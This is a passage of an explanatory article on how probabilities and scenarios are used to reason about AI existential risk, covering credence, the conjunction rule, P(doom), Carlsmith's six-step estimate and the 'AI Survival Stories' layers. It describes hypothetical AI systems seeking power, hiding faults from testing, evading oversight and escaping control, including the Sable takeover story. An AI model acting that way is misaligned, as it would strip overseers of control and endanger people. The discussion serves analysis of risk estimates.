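# Probabilities and scenarios in reasoning about AI risk

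## What it means to give a scenario a probability

Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) write scenarios, which describe one way events could go, in causal order. In one such scenario, a company automates its own research, loses control of the resulting AI and cannot shut it down. Others state probabilities, such as a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Many people do both and assign a probability to a scenario. Most of the probabilities are for an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No such catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can calculate its probability by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires.

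### Credence and frequency

If 3 of every 1,000 houses in a district burn in a year, the frequency of fires is 0.3%, and on one long-standing view that frequency is the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes problems with this view. A coin that nobody ever tosses has no frequency of heads, and a fair coin tossed only once has a frequency of either 0 or 1. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this limit on single cases, and held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all". The frequency also depends on which group is counted. A non-smoking man's chance of reaching 80 differs depending on whether he is counted among men or among non-smokers, and the frequencies alone do not determine which group to use. The choice is wider still for AI. No past invention has wiped out humanity,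 which is reassuring if AI belongs with inventions, but less so if it belongs with cases where a more capable species arrived among less capable ones.

The main alternative treats probability as a degree of belief, or credence. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, gives the example of a coin that has landed but is hidden under somebody's hand. The coin already shows either heads or tails, so "50%" describes an onlooker's ignorance, and means the onlooker would be willing to bet on heads at even odds. Someone with a credence of 30% in an event regards $30 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

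Defining credence by betting is difficult for extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. A person's credence in extinction therefore has to be the price they would call fair for a hypothetical bet. Some philosophers defend more objective interpretations of probability, such as how strongly the evidence supports a claim, but no instrument measures that for the fate of a civilisation. The probabilities people report for unprecedented events are credences.

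Credences still have to follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who has a credence of 75% that a claim is true and 30% that it is false. That person would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the person loses $5 whatever happens. Avoiding such losses requires credences to add up to 100% across any set of possibilities exactly one of which must be true. A second rule is that when new evidence rules out some possibilities, their credences should drop to zero and the others should grow in proportion until the total is 100% again. People who reason this way call themselves Bayesians, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes.

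Neither rule determines a person's starting credences. Bayesians disagree about what else should, and many accept any starting credences that are consistent with one another. Two people can therefore follow both rules, make no mistake in arithmetic, and still put the risk from AI at 1% and 60%. Choosing between their estimates requires looking at how each person reached theirs.

### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
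|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A written account of one way the future could go, with events in causal order | "A laboratory automates its research in 2029; a rival steals the system a month later" |
| Point estimate | A single number for a probability, with no range | "10%" |
| Probability distribution | A set of possible values with a weight on each | 30% on 2028, 25% on 2030, 25% on 2035, 20% on 2060 |
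| Mode | The value with the most weight | 2028, in the distribution above |
| Median | The value at which the running total of weights passes half | 2030 |
| Mean | The average of the values, counting each by its weight | About 2037 |
| Conditional probability | The probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true | An 80% chance of a flood downstream if heavy rain falls upstream |
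| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen | Of 100 events that a forecaster put at 70%, about 70 happen |

Suppose that the dates in the table are one person's beliefs about when AI will first outperform people at most work. That person could report 2028, 2030 or 2037, depending on whether they give the mode, the median or the mean. The small chance of a very late date raises the mean by years but doesn't change the mode. If a novelist asked this person for a date, the answer would probably be 2028, the likeliest year, even though the person thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be some other year. Real forecasts are often ranges. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who gave 5 to 20 years as his 95% interval for the arrival of superhuman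 AI. This interval doesn't tell us how likely a catastrophe is once superhuman AI arrives.

Calibration is the usual way to check a forecaster, and it requires many questions with known answers. A forecaster can build a track record on elections or on how next year's AI systems will score on tests. Whether that skill carries over to forecasting human extinction is a matter of judgment, because nobody would be alive to score the forecast if extinction happened.

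### Why a detailed story is improbable

Several things together can never be more probable than any one of them alone. This is the conjunction rule, and it follows from the way probabilities combine:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last factor is at most 1, so multiplying by it can't raise the result. If a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The story is more likely to be wrong than right, even though each step is likely. The result is about 60% if each step has a 95% chance, and about 11% if each has an 80% chance.

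The result depends on the words "if all the earlier ones have happened". If the writer had judged each step separately, ten probabilities of 90% would be compatible with any figure for the whole story from 0 to 90%. It would be 90% if one shared cause brought about either all ten steps or none. Steps in AI stories are often linked. For example, a world in which governments fail to inspect laboratories is plausibly also one in which laboratories hide their accidents. Multiplying the separate figures as if the steps were unrelated then gives too low a number.

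An outcome can be likely even when every detailed route to it is unlikely. A commuter may have a 95% chance of being at work by nine, but only a tiny chance of getting there by catching the 8:04, sitting in the third carriage and losing four minutes at the junction. Similarly, suppose someone writes ten mutually exclusive AI scenarios that all end in catastrophe, each with a probability of 3%. The probability of catastrophe is then at least 30%, even though each scenario is 97% likely to be false. It could be higher because the ten scenarios may not cover every route to catastrophe.

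Showing that a particular AI story is improbable does little to show that its outcome is improbable, and believing that the outcome is likely gives no support to the story's dates and characters. Psychologists have found that people often think a story is more likely when it has more convincing detail, even though adding detail cannot make it more probable.

### What error bars on a probability can mean

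A probability range such as "5% to 40%" is harder to interpret than a range of dates, because a single probability such as "20%" already expresses uncertainty. People use probability ranges to mean several different things.

Sometimes a range of probabilities shows disagreement among people rather than any one person's uncertainty. If the middle half of a survey's respondents gave answers between 5% and 40%, each respondent may still have been quite sure of one number.

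A range of probabilities sometimes reflects one forecaster's doubt about the inputs to a calculation. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the forecaster thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The product could be as low as 4% or as high as 64%. If the doubts about the two steps are unrelated, the average over the four combinations is 25%.

A range can also show how far new evidence would move an estimate, which can differ greatly between two people who both say "50%". For example, one urn might hold 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another an unknown mix of the two colors. For the first draw, 50% is a sensible credence in red for either urn. If ten balls in a row from each urn are then red, with the ball put back every time, the credence stays at 50% for the known urn but rises to about 92% for the unknown one, assuming every mix seemed equally likely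 at the start.

The effect of the error bars depends on the decision. Someone torn equally between 2% and 38% has an average of 20%, and if they act on that average, they will make the same single choice today as someone who is sure of 20%. The width of the error bars matters when they can wait and learn more before choosing. It also matters to people who refuse to average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a person with an imprecise credence might buy a bet at one price and sell it only at a higher one, with no single fair price between. Some analysts think this state of mind is more honest under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the probabilities or cannot even list the possible outcomes.

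### Where the two habits came from

Scenario planning began at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In the 1950s Herman Kahn and his colleagues there wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described a scenario as an attempt to describe in some detail "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. He denied that it was a prediction. He thought scenarios were valuable because they made analysts face details and dynamics that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and that even a few arbitrarily chosen cases could help. An improbable scenario can serve this purpose just as well as a probable one, and Kahn warned against keeping to the most probable cases, since history is full of events that observers would have found implausible beforehand.

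The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in business. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) uses archives to trace the method's move from thermonuclear defence to corporate strategy, and Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, gives his own account in *Scenarios* (1985). From 1965 the company planned with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would resemble the present. Longer-range studies then suggested that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers, and in 1971 Shell's planners began to try scenarios. The early ones only combined obvious uncertainties, and managers could not use them. Wack's team learned to separate what was uncertain from what was already determined. In his example, someone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges also knows that the flood will reach the cities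 downstream within days.

Shell's reputation rests largely on its scenarios having outlined the oil crisis of 1973. But the people who tell this story are mostly Shell veterans, and the company wrote so many scenarios that one would expect some to come close. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, count 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates from 1971 on. In one 1977 scenario, called "Carter Miracle", President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restored confidence.

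People disagreed almost from the start about whether scenarios should have probabilities. Wilkinson and Kupers report that the American school came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while Shell insisted only on plausibility. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, writes that Kahn had no use for probabilities either. Both accounts can be true, because two of Kahn's RAND colleagues, Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer, devised a more numerical method, cross-impact analysis. In the version Millett used at the Battelle research institute, experts listed up to 24 factors, gave each possible outcome of each factor a starting probability, and judged how much every outcome would raise or lower the others. A computer program then found the combinations of outcomes that came up most often, and those became the scenarios.

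Planners in the Shell tradition objected that a number makes one story look like the forecast, so that people stop thinking about the rest, and that teams can agree on plausible stories but rarely on probabilities. Millett answered that managers pick favourites anyway, usually the stories that suit the company's habits and wishes, and that they at least have to explain themselves if they state a probability. He was not neutral, having run more than 100 projects with scenario software of this kind. But Shell's own experience supports his point that managers pick favourites even without stated probabilities. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, when the planners offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess, and from 1989 two became the norm.

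The habit of stating credences about AI grew up instead among rationalists, an online community interested in sound reasoning that formed around the website LessWrong, and effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Rationalists took Bayesian philosophy as practical advice to attach a number to a belief, state it openly, and change it when evidence comes in. Effective altruists also needed numbers to compare unlikely disasters with certain but smaller harms such as malaria. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which did much to spread the practice, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 10%.

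### P(doom)

"P(doom)" is the community's shorthand for such a number, where P stands for probability. The earliest known use is in a 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler. For years the term was partly a dark joke. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, began to warn publicly of catastrophe.

Grey and Segerie (2025) define P(doom) in *The AI Risk Spectrum* as the subjective probability that AI will cause existentially catastrophic outcomes, and note that there is no standard method for calculating it. Published figures range from 0, for the investor Marc Andreessen, to above 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are answering different questions.

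People use "doom" to mean different outcomes. Some mean that everyone dies, while others include futures in which people survive but have no say over what happens. The essay *Varieties of Doom* even lists missing out on a utopian future. The choice of definition can more than double one person's estimate. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that building it would lead to human extinction.

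Many people give a probability without a time limit, and many don't state a condition their figure depends on. When the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving said 50% in October 2026, he meant 50% if somebody builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A listener who thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of ever existing, and who otherwise trusts Irving, should put the risk from superintelligence at 30%. Hinton has given two figures at once, more than 50% based on his own view of the arguments and 10–20% after allowing for other people's views.

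People who repeat a probability estimate can also drop its range. Grey and Segerie list Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, at 50%. In an August 2022 post, he had written that if transformative AI arrived very soon, he would have little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The 50% figure omits both that assumption and his wide uncertainty.

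A figure for P(doom) may come from multiplying probabilities, a survey, a computer model or a hunch, and the same figure can accompany very different scenarios. How people assign a probability to a scenario therefore matters, because it affects what anyone can conclude from it. It also matters whether a scenario with a probability leads to proportionate action, meaning effort and cost that match the size of the risk and how much the action would reduce it.

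## Carlsmith's six-step estimate, and the same sum done in reverse

A common way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened is to split it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the risk that people lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from them. Reviewers and professional forecasters have since given their own probabilities for his six steps, critics have attacked the method, and three philosophers have reversed the calculation by starting from the ways humanity could survive.

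### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith's argument concerns APS systems, his term for AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, like science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes plans and carries them out, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would do for it. He asked whether six things would all be true by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to be alive then.

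| Premise | Credence, if all the premises above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
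| The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the 65% for feasibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report and invited readers to replace. He thought developers would probably want planning and strategic awareness in their systems, because so many valuable tasks seem to need them. He gave a 20% probability to a future in which collections of narrow, specialised programs do the work instead.

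Carlsmith found alignment the hardest step to judge. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI goals that don't set it against the people it works for. Developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, and they don't choose or fully understand the resulting goals, so a system could easily end up with the wrong ones. But Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many such faults unless a system actively hid them, and he expected companies to be wary of systems they weren't sure about because of regulation, lawsuits and fear for their own safety. He gave this step a probability of 40%.

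If alignment is that hard and the unsafe systems are that tempting, he thought serious damage was more likely than not, because some developers are reckless and the careful ones feel pressure to keep up. He stopped at 65% partly because smaller accidents might frighten people into acting in time. He gave a 40% chance that damage of a trillion dollars would lead to humanity losing all power, since that is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and the world might still bring the problem under control. He had not thought much about the last premise.

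The two 40% figures lower the total the most, and doubling both would raise it to about 21%. AI progress can settle only the first two premises. Someone who already regards them as true and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets a total of about 10%.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat all of this as tentative. When he used low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He also had doubts about the picture as a whole, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of that type generally turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues already worried about AI, and he expected this to influence his thinking in ways he couldn't fully correct.

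In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't change the six credences in the report, so multiplying them no longer gives his overall estimate, and readers can't tell from them which steps he had changed his mind about.

### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Twelve people reviewed the report, and their totals run from 0.00002% to at least 77%, with a median just under 3%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest estimate, putting the alignment premise at 0.1% and the loss of power at 0.5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk from advanced AI, gave the highest. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises for the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, then decided that 4% was more accurate, and called the difference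 from Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty.

Reviewers who gave the same total risk could hold nearly opposite views about the individual premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace thought there was a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of serious damage if the first three premises held. The anonymous reviewer put the first probability at 90% and the second at 10%. New evidence that APS systems were close would therefore raise Wallace's total a great deal and the anonymous reviewer's hardly at all.

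In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. They first answered alone, then argued on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May. Carlsmith, whose employer had paid for the project, published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

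| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, median | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Overall figure given | 5%, later above 10% | 1% | At least 77% |

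The superforecasters gave the first three steps a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, and the last three a much lower one. Multiplying their medians for the first three steps gives a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to make, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three steps, their product is 0.5% and his is 25%, about fifty times as high. Part of that gap is ethical, because whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe depends on what one thinks of the AI systems that take over. Carlsmith regarded this as largely a question for philosophy, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters.

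The panel's overall figure of 1% is five times the product of its medians for the individual steps, which is 0.2%. Carlsmith noted the difference in a footnote without explaining it. Part of the cause may be arithmetic, since the median of several products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. Ann gives 90% and 20%, Bob gives 20% and 90%, and Cem gives 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But Ann's two answers multiply to 18%, as do Bob's, so the median of the three forecasters' products is 18%. People may also give a higher number when asked about the conclusion directly. Either way, 0.2% may be a figure that nobody on the panel believed, and 1% is the better summary of their view.

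The panel also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) arrives by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it does, out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, over a period 130 years longer than one ending in 2070.

Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the panel's. The panel's written arguments had not persuaded him, he doubted that a record on short-range questions carries over well to forecasts about 2070, and he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. He accepted that he had to move somewhat, because higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident.

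### The multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known objection to Carlsmith's method is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give too low an answer, whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate and put his chance at about 2%. Soares (2021) made the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and Carlsmith answered point by point.

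Soares began by arguing that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they drift towards 50% on any step they are asked about. Six steps at 50% give (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it reflected the multi-step method more than the actual risk.

Carlsmith anticipated this objection, and an appendix to his report shortens the argument to three steps, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. This is weak evidence in his favour, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps. Soares's check on himself is more informative. He quickly guessed 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-step version, which multiply to 77%. When he then guessed at all six steps he got 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy too. But that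 8-point drop is small compared with the gap between 69% and 5%, most of which comes from the two men's different beliefs about alignment and about how a crisis would end.

The objection also covers three separate mistakes, and Carlsmith's answers to them are not equally good.

One mistake is to set the conditional probabilities too low. By the fifth step, the forecaster should be imagining a world in which four worrying things have already happened. Soares argued that something is probably driving all four in such a world, so the remaining steps should look much more likely than they do today. Carlsmith agreed with the principle and suggested some common drivers, such as very fast AI progress or general incompetence in governments and companies. But he doubted that everything is correlated, since the technical difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how well society responds.

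Carlsmith conceded more on the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a total loss of human power. Soares thought that few systems would be able to cause that much damage but unable to take all power, so the world would rarely get a useful warning. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, as he thought they had wasted the warning from the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling. He cited the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island as a counterexample, but said he was thinking of revising the premise to link the two kinds of disaster more closely. Raising the premise's probability from 40% to 80% would by itself bring his total estimate to 10%.

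A second mistake is to forget that the conclusion can be true when a premise is false. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident although it never looked attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity with no strong incentive. Carlsmith said his product is a lower bound because it leaves out such cases, and he added a point or two to cover them. He argued that it misses little else, because nearly every story of AI taking power includes the damage, the loss of power and the catastrophe. Even if the missing routes carried as much risk as the six premises, the total would only double, so anyone who wants to get from 5% to 77% has to dispute the premises.

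The last mistake is harder to avoid, because it lies in choosing what counts as a step. Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument positively, as a list of ways for humanity to be fine, and gets a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Soares replied that this changes nothing, because any one item on the positive list is enough for safety, so the same drift towards 50% produces a 63 in 64 chance of safety. He said a fair test would make survival depend on several things at once. His example requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research community that takes the problem seriously. Moderate estimates of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster.

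Carlsmith objected that this example assumes humanity needs all three. Humanity might survive with 15 years, or a modest research community might solve an easy problem. He also held that some claims really are conjunctions. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you is unlikely however one words it, and a good breakdown separates the steps that are truly separate. He's right that this rules out a general ban on multiplying, but it's still unclear how to tell which steps are truly separate for an event with no precedents. The practical remedy, which Soares proposed, is to break down both disaster and survival into things that must all happen, and find out why the answers disagree.

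Eli Lifland, a forecaster who put the risk at 30%, had a related complaint. He thought asking for the probability of disaster makes people picture one dangerous system and ask whether it would succeed. He would rather ask how the world gets to a stable position in which no developer anywhere can still set off a disaster. The difference matters when there are many developers. If 20 developers each have an independent 97% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all 20 avoid it is 54%. Carlsmith agreed that such a position matters, but thought estimating the odds of a good future in general would mean considering misuse of AI, other disasters and much else that he had set aside.

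### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, take up something close to Soares's proposal. They ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI, and sort the answers into four stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
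- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful AI has such goals, but people reliably detect it and shut it down.

They treat the four stories as layers of safety, after the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which a disaster happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Humanity survives if any one layer holds, so the probability of doom is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They do this calculation for five imaginary people, using each person's estimate of the chance that each layer holds if the earlier ones have failed.

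| Layer | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer between 5% and 25%. That person's probability of doom runs from 32% to 81%. (The preprint gives the lower end as 24%, which is a slip, since 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

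This estimate, like Carlsmith's, multiplies probabilities to get the chance of doom, so fifty-fifty answers still push the result down. But a sceptic's doubts affect the two estimates differently. Someone who distrusts all speculative stories about the future might give each step of any such story a 20% chance. Applied to Carlsmith's six premises, that habit gives a 0.006% chance of catastrophe. Applied to the four survival stories, it gives a 41% chance, because each layer now has an 80% chance of failing. The same general suspicion can make doom look negligible or close to even odds, and it gives no basis for deciding which set of stories to doubt.

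Reversing the sum doesn't change the result for someone whose numbers are consistent. Carlsmith's positive appendix already used survival stories: a 35% chance that APS systems aren't feasible, then 65% that alignment isn't much harder, then 80% that the systems don't take over. Together they give the same 5% as his original estimate. The reversed version is useful because optimists have to say which layer they're counting on. Cappelen and colleagues consider someone who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will hold. To keep doom below 5%, that person still needs at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works in the remaining 20% of futures.

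The three philosophers argue that confidence of that kind is hard to justify. Scientific barriers would have to stop progress despite the money and talent now going into AI. Rivals would have to obey a ban that each would gain by breaking. AI systems would compete with people for resources and might resist control whatever their ultimate goals. Oversight has to be nearly perfect for a very long time, because small risks add up. A 0.1% risk each year leaves a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years.

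That last argument depends on the time horizon. Carlsmith asked about 2070, while the philosophers ask about the next few thousand years, so even someone who agrees with him about everything should give a higher total for their question than for his. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom, but not the loss of political control to AI alone. Carlsmith would probably count some futures in which people lose only political control as catastrophes.

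Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the case against the alignment layer. He argues that Cappelen and colleagues never show that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since nation-states also have conflicting goals and seek power, yet mostly don't wipe one another out. Cappelen and colleagues reply in *Responses to Critics* that deterrence keeps states in check, but only works between parties of roughly comparable strength. They add that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely to succeed, only that it might well fail. That claim is enough for their calculation, but it also means that their higher totals depend on numbers they chose as illustrations.

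### Whether the layers fail together

Cappelen and colleagues define each probability as conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so their calculation doesn't require the layers to be independent. But people may still judge each layer by itself and multiply the results.

The philosophers' own examples show how much this matters. Suppose someone can't decide whether the strong optimist or the pessimist is right, and gives each a 50% chance. Each layer, taken alone, then has a 50% chance of failing, as it does for the moderate optimist. But the chance that all four fail is the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, which is about 33%, more than five times the moderate optimist's 6.25%. If scientific barriers fail to stop AI, that is evidence for the pessimist's view, so the chance that a ban fails too rises from 50% to 82%. If the ban does fail, the chance that alignment fails is 89%, and if alignment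 fails as well, the chance that oversight fails is 90%. Multiplying four 50% chances leaves out these updates, which is the first of the mistakes Soares warned about.

The philosophers concede that their layers overlap in this way. Fallible people design both the alignment methods and the oversight, and a strategic conflict between AI and humanity would strain both.

The success of one layer can also make another more likely to fail. In the philosophers' "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. Successful oversight removed the best chance of a ban. Conversely, an early failure of oversight that people survive could frighten them into a ban. Such links make it less likely that every layer fails,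 so dependence between layers doesn't always raise the total.

Engineers who rely on several safeguards face the same problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) includes a calculation that puts the chance of disaster at one in ten billion, assuming that safety techniques fail independently and that disaster requires all of them to fail at once. A 1% chance of a flaw that defeats every technique would make the true figure at least a hundred million times larger. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any possibility over another, the relations between the layers of *AI Survival Stories* make doom more probable than it first seems. He adds that uncertainty about the options and about the full list of possible states affects any such estimate.

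Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that omitting a survival story makes doom look too likely, while omitting a route to disaster makes it look too unlikely. His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He therefore treats sums like Carlsmith's as lower bounds and the survival-story sum as an upper bound. A lower bound can't exceed an upper bound, so a person who accepted both Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% would have made a mistake somewhere, if both sums used the same definition of catastrophe.

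Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and are willing to add Dung's story as a fifth layer. If it had a 20% chance of holding, the pessimist's 65.6% would fall to 52%. They doubt that their total is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will miss a party, where a list of the usual reasons covers nearly everything that could keep the friend away. But people know those reasons from experience. Nobody has that experience with powerful AI, so it's harder to know how much their list leaves out.

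### A predictable ending with an unpredictable path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They argue that companies can't choose what the finished system will want, because they train AI by adjusting vast quantities of numbers until it performs well, without understanding what the numbers do. In their view, a superintelligence with alien goals would use the world's resources to pursue them and would outmatch anyone who tried to stop it. Methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work on the first try against one capable of defeating humanity.

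The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control and ends up destroying humanity. The authors offer it as an illustration and don't expect events to follow it. They say that only the ending is predictable. Yudkowsky has long used chess to make this point. An amateur playing a far stronger program can't foresee its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program, but the amateur can safely predict who will win.

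It is better to ask Yudkowsky and Soares where their confidence in the ending comes from than to point out that Sable's particular plan is far-fetched. As with the commuter and the 8:04 train, that objection doesn't answer them. In chess, the confidence comes from a very large number of finished games with fixed rules and a known goal. There are no finished games against a superintelligence, so the confidence has to rest on general claims about what training produces and whether people can correct it. In the philosophers' terms, Yudkowsky and Soares are saying that alignment and oversight will almost certainly fail, which leaves only the plateaus, and they call for a worldwide ban.

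In a 2021 exchange with Carlsmith, Soares wrote that alignment methods would have to keep working when a system enters the real world and its circumstances change greatly, and that making them good enough for that would take a lot of clever and probably slow work. Carlsmith doubted that there would be one moment when somebody presses "a big red deploy button" and hopes for the best. He expected developers to use increasingly capable systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong, withdraw them and learn, with weaker AI helping them study stronger AI.

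The dispute is therefore about whether lessons from controllable systems apply to systems that could escape control. If they do, the outcome does depend on the path to superintelligence, because learning those lessons early and moving slowly gives better odds than rushing. Someone who thinks alignment is 80% likely to fail, and that oversight is then 80% likely to fail too, would put the chance of disaster once superintelligence exists at 64%. A 64% chance would be a very strong reason not to build it, but it is well short of the certainty in the book's title.

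## "Dissolving" AI risk: error bars on every step

Carlsmith multiplied six single numbers, although he was unsure of all of them. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, thought the calculation should include this uncertainty. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), he replaced each number in a chain like Carlsmith's with the spread of answers from a survey. He concluded that if anyone builds AGI, the risk that it escapes control and causes a catastrophe is about 1.6%. When he asked the same people for that risk directly, their average answer was 23%.

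### A survey and 5,000 draws

Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund wanted arguments that might change its views on AI, and put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI arrived. Bates searched online forums for models that gave a probability for every step and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. He then surveyed readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom called themselves at least marginally expert.

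| Step, if AGI exists and all the steps above hold | Average, everyone | Average, experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
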